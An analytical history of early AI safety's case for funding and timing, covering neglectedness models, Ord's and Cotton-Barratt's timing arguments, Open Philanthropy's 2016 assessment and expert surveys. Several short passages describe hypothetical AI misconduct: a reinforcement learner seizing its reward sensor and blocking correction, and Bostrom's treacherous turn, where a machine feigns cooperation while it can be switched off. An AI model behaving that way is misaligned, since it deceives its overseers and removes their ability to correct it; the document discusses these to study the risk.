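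The formula also fails when nobody has spent anything on a problem, because any gift is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that somebody is already spending at least $1 million on every problem, unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

For some problems, such as giving a laptop to every child, we can estimate the resources needed quite well. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt wrote about problems where we cannot guess the resources needed even to within a factor of ten. His examples included fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers), building machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. Friendly AI researchers hoped to do something much like the last of these.

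He simplified by supposing that each problem is solved all at once, when total spending reaches some threshold. If we think only that the threshold lies between $1 million and $1 trillion, he recommended treating each tenfold step in that range as equally likely to contain it. There are six steps, so the chance of success is one in six by the time spending reaches $10 million and one in two by $1 billion. In general, for a range from x to y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is log(z/x) divided by log(y/x).

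This is why early work on a problem of unknown difficulty can have a fair chance of being decisive. Raising total spending from $5 million to $10 million gives about a 5 per cent chance of success, and so does raising it from $5 billion to $10 billion, which costs a thousand times as much. If researchers spend $10 million and fail, they learn that the problem is not among the easiest. The remaining probability then covers five tenfold steps in spending, and the next doubling has a 6 per cent chance of success.

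A sceptic can object to how the model represents ignorance. If we spread our belief evenly over dollars instead, the chance of success by $10 million is less than one in 100,000, because nearly all the dollars between a million and a trillion lie near the top. Cotton-Barratt's choice seems better for somebody who has no idea of the scale, since an even spread over dollars means being almost certain that the problem will cost at least $10 billion. But few people are that ignorant. Cotton-Barratt noted that we can be almost sure an extra $100 won't solve fusion today, because we can see that the solution isn't close. Somebody who thought that alignment depended on AI techniques nobody had yet invented could have made the same objection to spending another $10 million in 2014.

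He also considered projects whose cost is partly predictable. If a project needs an unknown amount of invention plus $1 billion of routine construction, it cannot cost less than $1 billion, so the first few million dollars no longer have a special advantage.

His fusion example shows which errors matter. He supposed that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the world spent $5 billion a year on it, and that there was a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its current level. Most solvable problems get solved eventually, so he valued extra research mainly for bringing the solution sooner. The expected benefit is (1,000/5) × 0.5/ln(100), or about $22 for every dollar spent.

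If reaching an even chance took 10,000 times as much work as people have done, instead of 100 times, the return would only fall from $22 to $11, because the logarithm would only double. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness. He thought this was fortunate, since tractability involves the most guesswork.

But if the chance of success within 100 times past spending is 5 per cent, the return falls from $22 to about $2. At half of one per cent it falls to 22 cents, and the research no longer pays for itself. The logarithm makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes about how much work a soluble problem needs, but not to mistakes about whether the problem is soluble or whether anyone can usefully begin yet. Cotton-Barratt included both exceptions in his model. His examples were perpetual motion, which is impossible, and sending people to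 other stars, which we cannot do soon.

This limits the model's use for AI safety. It is a good answer to the complaint that alignment might take ten thousand times more work than anyone had yet done. But it can't be used to settle whether any useful work was possible before the relevant machines existed, as some critics might doubt, because the answer to that question is an input to Cotton-Barratt's formula.

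### How small the field was

MIRI claimed to choose its work by these standards. In *AI and Effective Altruism* (August 2015), it said its ties with effective altruists came largely from using "the same kind of criteria" as they did, and it described its research as a search for tractable and neglected theoretical problems. It called itself the only organisation specialising in long-term technical research on alignment.

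MIRI compared its work to saving part of each month's pay for a child's college fund. A tiny contribution to a larger effort can be worthwhile, as with voting, but the comparison does not show that this effort was making progress. Unlike a parent, who can check the fund's balance, MIRI had no comparable way to check whether its mathematics was helping to make a safer machine.

The evidence of neglect was much better. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of a brief investigation, listed the organisations in the field and their known funding. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014. FHI had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2013, which also covered its work on other subjects. The Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too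 new to have figures.

The two established institutes together therefore had a little over $2 million a year. Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's grants was meant to last three years, so it added about $3.3 million a year and more than doubled the total. Under the formula, that gift was extremely valuable, but it also made each later dollar worth less than half as much as before.

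About 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million, roughly ten times Musk's donation. The applications showed that people were willing to do the work if more money were available. They were weaker evidence that the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the programme also invited proposals on labour markets, legal liability and the ethics of self-driving cars, and researchers apply for grants of all kinds.

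People could also disagree about what counted as spending on the problem. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, wrote that the world was spending billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable. Some of that work would make machines more reliable or easier to understand. 80,000 Hours normally leaves out such indirect effort when it scores neglectedness, and allows for it by lowering the score for tractability. That is reasonable if people remember to lower the tractability score. If ordinary AI engineering was going to solve most of the alignment problem anyway, a million dollars for MIRI was closer to a 0.02 per cent increase in the relevant effort than to a 20 per cent one. MIRI answered that ordinary research aimed at better decisions by whatever measure the programmer chose, and would not by itself produce the right measure.

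### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2016

Karnofsky had publicly criticised MIRI's case in 2012, but by 2016 he supported funding work on AI risk. In a post that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the cause to have "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". Open Philanthropy would give it more senior staff time in 2016 than any other focus area.

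Karnofsky based his case for the problem's importance on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and said he could defend a figure of at least 1 per cent with much greater confidence. He worried about misuse by governments or terrorists as well as accidents with systems that pursued badly specified goals. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, whereas MIRI thought disaster was probable if AI research continued on its existing course. They could still agree about funding because Karnofsky thought the stakes were high enough to justify it even after a large discount for uncertainty.

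Karnofsky found that only a few organisations concentrated on the risks from AI, and that their staff included few people with much experience of mainstream machine learning. Mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to take up the subject. Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder giving on Musk's scale, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky still thought the case that the work was neglected left "plenty of room for doubt", because well-funded AI companies had expressed interest in reducing the risks and might end up doing all the useful work.

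Tractability had long been his "biggest reservation", because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work to make it safe "could easily be futile". He changed his mind partly because he now thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, in which case present techniques were more likely to be relevant. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that there were technical problems worth studying whenever it arrived.

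One of these problems concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A program that plays Atari games can raise its reward only by playing better. A much more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it could make the sensor that records its reward show the maximum, and then prevent anyone from correcting it. This would perfectly solve the task as defined. The system might still behave well in every test, because it would need wide access to the world to find this strategy. Researchers could start looking for better designs before such a system existed.

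This was a more specific case for tractability than the early researchers had usually offered. It identified questions that a machine learning student could start working on. But the fact that a question is interesting isn't evidence that answering it will make a future system safe, and Karnofsky admitted that there were "real questions" about how much worthwhile work existed. He concluded that the potential was reasonable, and that this was enough given the cause's importance and neglectedness.

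That conclusion is legitimate if the three criteria multiply, because very high scores on two can make up for a middling score on the third. Multiplying them also means the whole case depended on tractability not being close to zero, and that was the claim with the least evidence. 80,000 Hours' own questions for judging tractability include whether rigorous studies support some way of making progress, whether anybody can cheaply test a promising idea, and whether related work has a good record. For superintelligence in 2014, the answers were no, hardly, and perhaps. Supporters could point to another possibility on the same list, that an unlikely approach might make a huge contribution if it worked.

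Karnofsky thought that even if the research itself proved useless, grants would increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks, and those people might do something valuable later. This was plausible, and he believed philanthropy had often succeeded by slowly supporting growing fields. But the claim was also very hard to disprove within the life of a grant, because almost any project trains someone, even if it fails.

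To test his views, he approached 35 AI researchers outside his circle, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25 of them. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most of the people he spoke to seemed broadly supportive. But most had spent little time on the subject, and several prominent researchers whom Open Philanthropy suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations made it less likely that experts knew of a decisive objection, but they could not provide expert confirmation that the research would work.

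He also thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already encouraged exaggerated media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject. The usual picture of diminishing returns omits this risk, because in it each extra dollar does less good than the last but never does harm. The field's small size made good work more valuable, but it also meant that a few clumsy projects could hurt the field's reputation for years.

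### What growth does to an argument from neglect

An argument from neglect becomes weaker as more people accept it. Suppose a field grows from spending $6 million a year, roughly the scale of early AI safety after Musk's gift, to spending $600 million. An extra million dollars would have raised the field's resources by 17 per cent before the growth, but would raise them by only 0.17 per cent afterwards. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, the extra million does about one ninetieth as much good as before.

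The same is true of people. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, a problem with $10 million a year or 100 full-time staff gets eight points for neglectedness, and one with $1 billion or 10,000 staff gets four. That difference is significant because 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more effective to work on than another when their total scores differ by at least four points. If money and staff give different scores, it uses the lower one, so a well-funded field can count as crowded even if few people work in it.

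The budgets of 2013 to 2015 therefore cannot justify a donation or career choice made a decade later. Anyone still arguing from neglect needs current figures for money and staff. A much larger field offers the same return only if its work has become more important or more tractable. The work could be more important if dangerous machines are expected sooner, and more tractable if experiments have improved.

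Karnofsky had used a more flexible idea of neglect in 2016, when he said that the amount of work was "well short of what it productively could be". A field with thousands of researchers can still be neglected in this sense if it has enough good problems for thousands more. Its supporters then have to show that those problems are worth solving, and can no longer rely much on small budgets as evidence of neglect.

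## Why start decades before the technology existed?

Someone can agree that a problem is huge, neglected and solvable but still think people should work on it later. In 2014, most of the experts FHI had surveyed expected human-level AI to be decades away, so early AI safety researchers needed a reason not to wait. A supporter of their cause wrote the most careful analysis of the question and concluded that much of the research should wait.

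### Ord's reasons to wait and to start

In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the FHI philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. His reason for waiting was "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to prevent it. Ord imagined a woman who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the biggest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was more important. She could not have known any of this beforehand, but she could have relied less on luck by waiting.

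Ord also described several kinds of work that are worth more when done early. One is course setting, or checking whether a movement is heading in the right direction. If effective altruists are training specialists in one risk when they should be training generalists, they lose more each year they fail to notice. Another is self-improvement. A student gains more from a degree at 20 than at 50 because they have longer to use it, and an organisation that becomes less likely to collapse benefits in every later year.

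The third is growth. Ord expected money invested at an ordinary return to buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting could increase the available labour much more, because recruits bring in more recruits. He thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. A movement that grows by 10 per cent a year is 17 times as large after 30 years. Ord didn't expect such growth to continue once most people who were naturally interested had joined, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

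Ord thought these effects were large. He guessed that research on specific risks done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting could have ten times as much value. He also cited an FHI survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading AI researchers. With 25 to 35 years available, he recommended spending more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until afterwards.

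Ord's argument was awkward for MIRI, whose main work was specific research. He allowed for some early research, which might show whether the risk was credible, give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, or keep supporters interested in a cause that would otherwise seem too abstract. But in each case the benefit comes from how the research affects later work. On this view, a theorem that never helped anyone build a safe machine could still be worth proving if it brought a hundred mathematicians into the field.

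### Preparing for an early arrival

Ord later added a note to his essay describing an argument from his FHI colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt, which he called a major additional reason for early research. Nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it comes late, thousands of people will have had decades to prepare, but if it comes early, only the few already working on the problem can prepare. Each of those few therefore makes more difference if AI comes early, which may outweigh the lower probability of that happening.

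Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He again assumed logarithmic returns, which make the value of an extra year of work on a scenario proportional to

p × n / r

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total amount of work that people will do on it before AI arrives.

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 15 years, with an average of 50 researchers working on safety until then, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 50 years, with an average of 5,000. Suppose also that present work is equally relevant in both cases.

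| | AI in 15 years | AI in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Average number of researchers | 50 | 5,000 |
| Researcher-years before AI arrives | 750 | 250,000 |
| Probability divided by researcher-years | 0.000133 | 0.000002 |

An extra year of work aimed at the early scenario is worth about 67 times as much as one aimed at the late scenario, even though the early scenario is only a fifth as likely. The early scenario would still be the better target if its probability were only 1 per cent. But the advantage depends heavily on how the field grows. If the field instead adds the same number of people every year, rising from 50 to 5,000 over the 50 years, people do about 11,900 researcher-years of work before an early arrival and about 126,000 before a late one. The advantage then falls to a factor of about two.

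This calculation assumes that work done now does not affect how much work others do later, which Cotton-Barratt did not believe. So he built a second model in which effort grows exponentially, and anybody who increases the total work done so far by 1 per cent also makes every later total 1 per cent larger. With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 750 researcher-years or 250,000, so the size of the later field no longer matters. If people have already done equal amounts of work on both scenarios, only the probabilities count, and work on the late scenario is worth five times as much.

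Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. To get realistic numbers, he asked FHI researchers to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. In the first model, multiplying these figures makes work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. In the second model, the median estimates make work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

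These estimates are weak evidence. They came from between five and eight people at one institute, who estimated the probabilities after a group discussion. The estimates also varied widely. In the first model, the lowest estimates of each quantity together make the later scenario about eight times as valuable to work on, while the highest make the early one about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither scenario was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on, and that the field might be neglecting the early one.

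He also suggested why people might neglect it. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, the early work will look foolish in most of the other 99 per cent of cases, and it is hard to ask somebody to spend twenty years on that. If the field's members seemed confident that AI was coming soon and were wrong, people might also stop listening to them about the likelier case that AI would arrive later.

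The case for early spending is stronger when people expect AI sooner. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats AGI in under ten years as a real risk and is subtitled "why we should probably be spending more now".

### Research that extra people cannot hurry

Adding people speeds up work only if they can do different parts of it at the same time. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought the most likely reason for failing to get Friendly AI was the "total serial research depth" of the theory, the number of steps that have to follow one another. Suppose the theory needs ten discoveries, each taking three years and depending on the one before. That takes thirty years, whether ten people work on it or ten thousand. If researchers start in 2014 and human-level AI arrives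 in 2040, they will have made eight of the ten discoveries.

Yudkowsky thought that developing AI without a theory of how to make it Friendly was easier to divide among many teams than Friendly AI research, and gained more from raw computing power. This led him to the strange conclusion that slower economic growth was good news, because it would give Friendly AI researchers more time before dangerous AI arrived. He said he would rather it arrived in 2055 than in 2035. He was even reluctant to publish his ideas for making countries richer.

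One reader replied that institutions such as peer review already let people divide naturally sequential work, and that mathematicians had explored new areas quickly as a result. According to a reader's answer in the discussion thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also appears to have rejected the claim that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research. Ord included serial depth among his reasons for starting early but was less certain of it than of the others. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

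Some of the research surely had to happen in order. But this justifies starting decades early only if the sequence is very long, and nobody in 2013 knew how many steps there were. That uncertainty gives some support to starting early, since a late start is much harder to make up for if the sequence turns out to be long.

### The alien message and MIRI's "Why start now?"

The best-known argument for starting early is a comparison usually credited to Stuart Russell. It appeared in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a May 2014 newspaper article that Russell signed with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. If a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, we would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but they thought people were treating AI more or less this way. Time's *Stuart Russell*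 describes a later version from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

The comparison works well against people who think a distant arrival is a reason to do nothing. But it leaves out both difficulties that Ord and Cotton-Barratt were trying to address. Everybody who reads the message knows that the aliens are coming and roughly when, whereas many AI researchers doubted that superintelligence was coming at all. The comparison also doesn't show which preparations would help against aliens we know nothing about. People will build AI themselves. This supports starting early, because they can influence how it turns out, but it also supports waiting, because they will learn much more about it as they go.

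In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013) pointed to incentives to answer the complaint that the AI transition was too far off. They argued that companies gain more from developing AI quickly than from developing it safely, and that scientists get carried away. They quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when you see something "technically sweet" you do it first and argue about the consequences afterwards. They also listed work people could already do. Much of it, such as forecasting, comparing AI with other risks and raising awareness, was what Ord would soon call course setting and growth. Ord could accept that part without accepting their proposals for technical research.

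MIRI gave the fullest defence of starting technical research. Its research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), ended with a section called "Why Start Now?". Soares and Fallenstein admitted that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin aligning real ones. So they proposed to study questions that any such system would raise, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. These included how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself, and what would make it accept correction from its programmers.

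Soares and Fallenstein supported their case for early theoretical work with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves don't follow from one another by necessity as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers could now see what their practical shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of theory for general intelligence before anybody built the machine. They conceded that in other fields application had often come before theory.

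Early safety researchers also tried to choose problems that people could not leave to future AI systems. An early AI system might help improve computer vision, since better vision would serve its own purposes. But if it had a reason to deceive its programmers, they could hardly trust it to design a method for correcting it.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, but called that a hazard of any work done in advance. They said the choice was between starting now and trying to produce all the theory "at the last minute", and suspected that people who preferred to wait were biased against wasted effort. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a revised version, says more soberly that early work may prove irrelevant, but that making no preparations at all is a substantially larger risk.

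That is true, but Ord had suggested spending the first decade mainly on building up people, money and knowledge, and doing more of the research in the decades after that, rather than leaving everything to the last minute. MIRI's section doesn't address this alternative. A better defence of the agenda uses Ord's own exception, that some early research is needed to attract the later researchers, or Cotton-Barratt's point that there might not be time to wait for them.

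### The case for waiting

Someone who takes the danger completely seriously can still make a powerful case for delay. Suppose 50 researchers work for 15 years, but their work is only a tenth as useful as later work because they cannot yet see the problem clearly. They produce the equivalent of 75 later researcher-years, which a later field of 5,000 people would match in less than six days.

The later researchers would also have real systems to study. MIRI's theory concerned idealised agents that calculate the best way to achieve their goals. If the first powerful machines worked on other principles, even a perfect theory of such agents might be of little use to the people building those machines. Online sceptics in 2015 imagined Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945. He might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. The advice would not have been stupid,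 but nobody had yet built the networks that hackers would attack. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Early work can also do harm if it is wrong. The first people in a field choose its vocabulary and problems and train those who follow. If they have misunderstood the danger, their misunderstanding will spread as the field grows. Ord's argument for early course setting assumes that people can tell which course is better, and nearsightedness makes that harder too.

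### Replies to the case for waiting

The comparison with six days of later work holds only if the 5,000 later researchers exist and have time to work, which never happens in Cotton-Barratt's early scenario. They must also be able to do the early researchers' work in parallel, which is impossible for anything that has to happen in sequence.

Supporters of early research answered the Turing example by saying that they wanted to find out what sort of problem they faced, not to write a program for a machine of 2075. Some problems seemed to affect very broad classes of machine. For instance, long before anybody had a system that could do so on a dangerous scale, people had noticed that a reinforcement learner might tamper with its own reward.

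Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to designs and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator. Instead, the algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could never have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. The result supports the claim that powerful search finds solutions its designers did not imagine. But it also supports waiting for better systems, because the researchers learned this by building a system and observing it.

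A stronger reply is that experiments on weak machines may mislead people. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates only while people can switch it off, because cooperation is then the best way to achieve its goals. Researchers who tested it during that time would find nothing wrong. Tests could also miss a flaw without the machine deceiving anyone. Animal brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without developing a defence against heroin, because no animal could make heroin until humans learned how. Similarly, a design could work well in every machine too weak to exploit its flaw. If that is how AI fails, better tools are not enough, and somebody has to find the flaw by reasoning.

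Waiting is also dangerous if the transition is fast. Muehlhauser and Bostrom described a "computing overhang", in which hardware keeps getting cheaper for decades while nobody knows how to write the software for general intelligence. When somebody succeeds, there is already enough hardware to run a vast number of copies of the software at once, and there may be very little time for careful testing. People who expected the transition to take decades had much less reason to accept this argument.

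Another reason to start early was that people are bad at guessing how long a new kind of problem will take. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, hoped to make significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Researchers were still working on language nearly sixty years later. Alignment might likewise need more than twenty-five years.

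These replies justify having some people work on theory in 2014, especially on problems that would matter if AI came early or that experiments were unlikely to reveal, but they don't show that most of the available effort should have gone into it. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* (Pablo, Leo and Gertler), an entry in the EA Forum's reference guide, similarly recommends a mixture of work aimed at different periods.

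### What time could settle

Several of these disagreements were about facts that nobody could know in 2014 but that people could check later: whether early recruiting would produce a much larger field, whether the leading AI systems would resemble the agents in MIRI's theory, and whether progress on safety would speed up when more people joined. People could also test whether the theory was useful, and by 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, as a commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* observed.

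We cannot judge who reasoned well from the date human-level AI arrives alone. Cotton-Barratt's early period runs to 2035. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, it may still have been reasonable in 2015 to give early arrival a 10 per cent chance and to prepare for it.

The treacherous turn is even harder to test. If weak systems resist correction or deceive people, researchers can study the problem directly, which somewhat weakens the case for working it out in advance. But if weak systems behave well, that doesn't show whether the danger is real, because people who expect a treacherous turn and people who think the danger is imaginary would both predict it.

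## What did academic researchers object, and how were they answered?

Most academic AI researchers wrote nothing about superintelligence before 2016, so evidence of their views comes from the few times someone asked them.

The most official discussion began in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. He felt that the society would have to say something sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines, according to Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became prominent sceptics about AI risk. The group met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular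 biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel members who studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to more immediate problems. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, contrasted AI researchers, who openly called their own progress disappointing, with the biologists in 1975, who had suddenly gained the power to modify genes.

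The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely one was. This request is hard to reconcile with the panel's confidence, since it is hard to know that something is improbable before defining it. Horvitz and Selman mentioned that the scientists had reasons for feeling comfortable but did not say what those reasons were.

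At least one member, David McAllester, was not comfortable. He chaired the discussion of long-term control and thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, which he called an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected McAllester's remarks, along with those of about a dozen other researchers, in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex post.

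A 2012 book reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* with two short replies. Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, agreed with much of it. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought it reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He believed a breakthrough might come soon, named deep learning as a promising area, and warned that dismissing the dangers could prove a historic mistake. About five years after the panel met, Selman reported in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. Researchers still did not agree on what to do.

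In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Muehlhauser questioned Pei Wang of Temple University, one of the few academics who worked on AGI directly. Wang accepted that AGI would need careful effort to turn out well, but rejected nearly everything the Singularity Institute proposed to do about it. He said that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach and had "not bothered to criticize it".

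From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, sent written questions to researchers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists some of the questions, including one that asked for the years by which each person saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The index *Interview series on risks from AI* lists more than two dozen people, including established figures such as Nils Nilsson, Alan Bundy and John Laird. Kruel chose whom to ask and they chose whether to answer, so the interviews don't show how common each opinion was.

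When David Krueger joined Yoshua Bengio's leading deep learning group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry about AI, or might be looking forward to it replacing humanity. By his account, most of them hadn't thought about it. After *Superintelligence* appeared, Bengio played down the danger on Radio Canada, then sent the interview to the group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger objected, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. He remembers Bengio blaming the alarm on too much science fiction, and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Krueger was recalling the argument a decade later, and he thinks he was right. Still, the 66 replies are some evidence that people who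 had not thought about the subject were willing to argue about it once somebody raised it, and Bengio later changed his mind.

### "It is too far away"

Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. His argument was that Mars might become overpopulated one day, but nobody can usefully work on the problem now because everything about it depends on how people get there and how they live. Ng saw no path from the systems he was building to a superintelligent one, so he thought there was nothing to make safe.

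Stuart Russell answered that humanity was in effect already planning the move to Mars, with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived, since companies were paying AI researchers to try to build human-level machines. Slate Star Codex quotes his reply to people who saw no conceivable risk for centuries, which was that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently stated that nobody would ever extract atomic energy.

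The Rutherford story is good evidence that a leading expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is a single case, and Russell picked it because the expert was wrong. A working reactor also came nine years after Szilard's idea, which gave physicists some time to think about safety once they knew what they were building. McAllester argued more modestly that nobody could predict the date. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. Someone who accepts that range has no reason to panic but can't assume there is plenty of time.

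Alexander thought the two sides were closer than the newspapers suggested. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the most vocal sceptic, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it". Horvitz said that the stakes justified some investment even if the chance was small. Alexander concluded that both sceptics and believers wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work, and that neither side wanted AI research banned.

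That oversimplifies a little. Alexander had help from people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and he included only researchers who took the possibility of superintelligence or its dangers seriously. LeCun was also thinking of ethics panels like those set up for biology in the 1970s, which are very different from MIRI's mathematical work. Still, the concession matters because, if a few people should start now, the problem being far off affects only how many people should work on it, and at the time very few did.

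### The dispute over what experts believed

Both sides also claimed to have the experts behind them. In September 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He had sent one question to 193 distinguished researchers whom AAAI had named fellows, and 80 answered. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent (six people) chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent chose more than twenty-five years, and 25 per cent chose never.

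Etzioni was partly responding to the FHI survey by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which Ord had cited and *Superintelligence* had used. In 2016, a team led by Katja Grace sent a third survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015.

| Survey | Replies | What respondents had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | About 170 of 549 people | A machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Even chance by 2040 (median) |
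| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows | Superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it | 7.5 per cent said within 25 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 authors | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance within 45 years |

These results conflict much less than the headlines did. Müller and Bostrom's respondents typically gave a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of human-level AI. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence some decades later would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, as most of the AAAI fellows did.

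Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close. When Müller and Bostrom asked about danger, more than half of their respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

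Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's question could not support his headline. But their own evidence, Müller and Bostrom's survey, had weaknesses. About two thirds of the replies came from people at two conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI, who were likely to take the idea seriously. Only 29 of the hundred most cited AI researchers replied, and on average they gave an 8 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with 18 per cent for the whole sample. The exchange was also bad-tempered. Etzioni had printed a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, and later apologised for it.

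Grace's survey is the best of the three because it had the most respondents and drew them from mainstream machine learning. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Some respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument about badly specified goals. About 70 per cent of them called the problem at least moderately important, but over 60 per cent thought working on it was less valuable at present than working on other problems in AI. Many mainstream machine learning researchers thus seem to have held a position close to Ng's, but without his ridicule.

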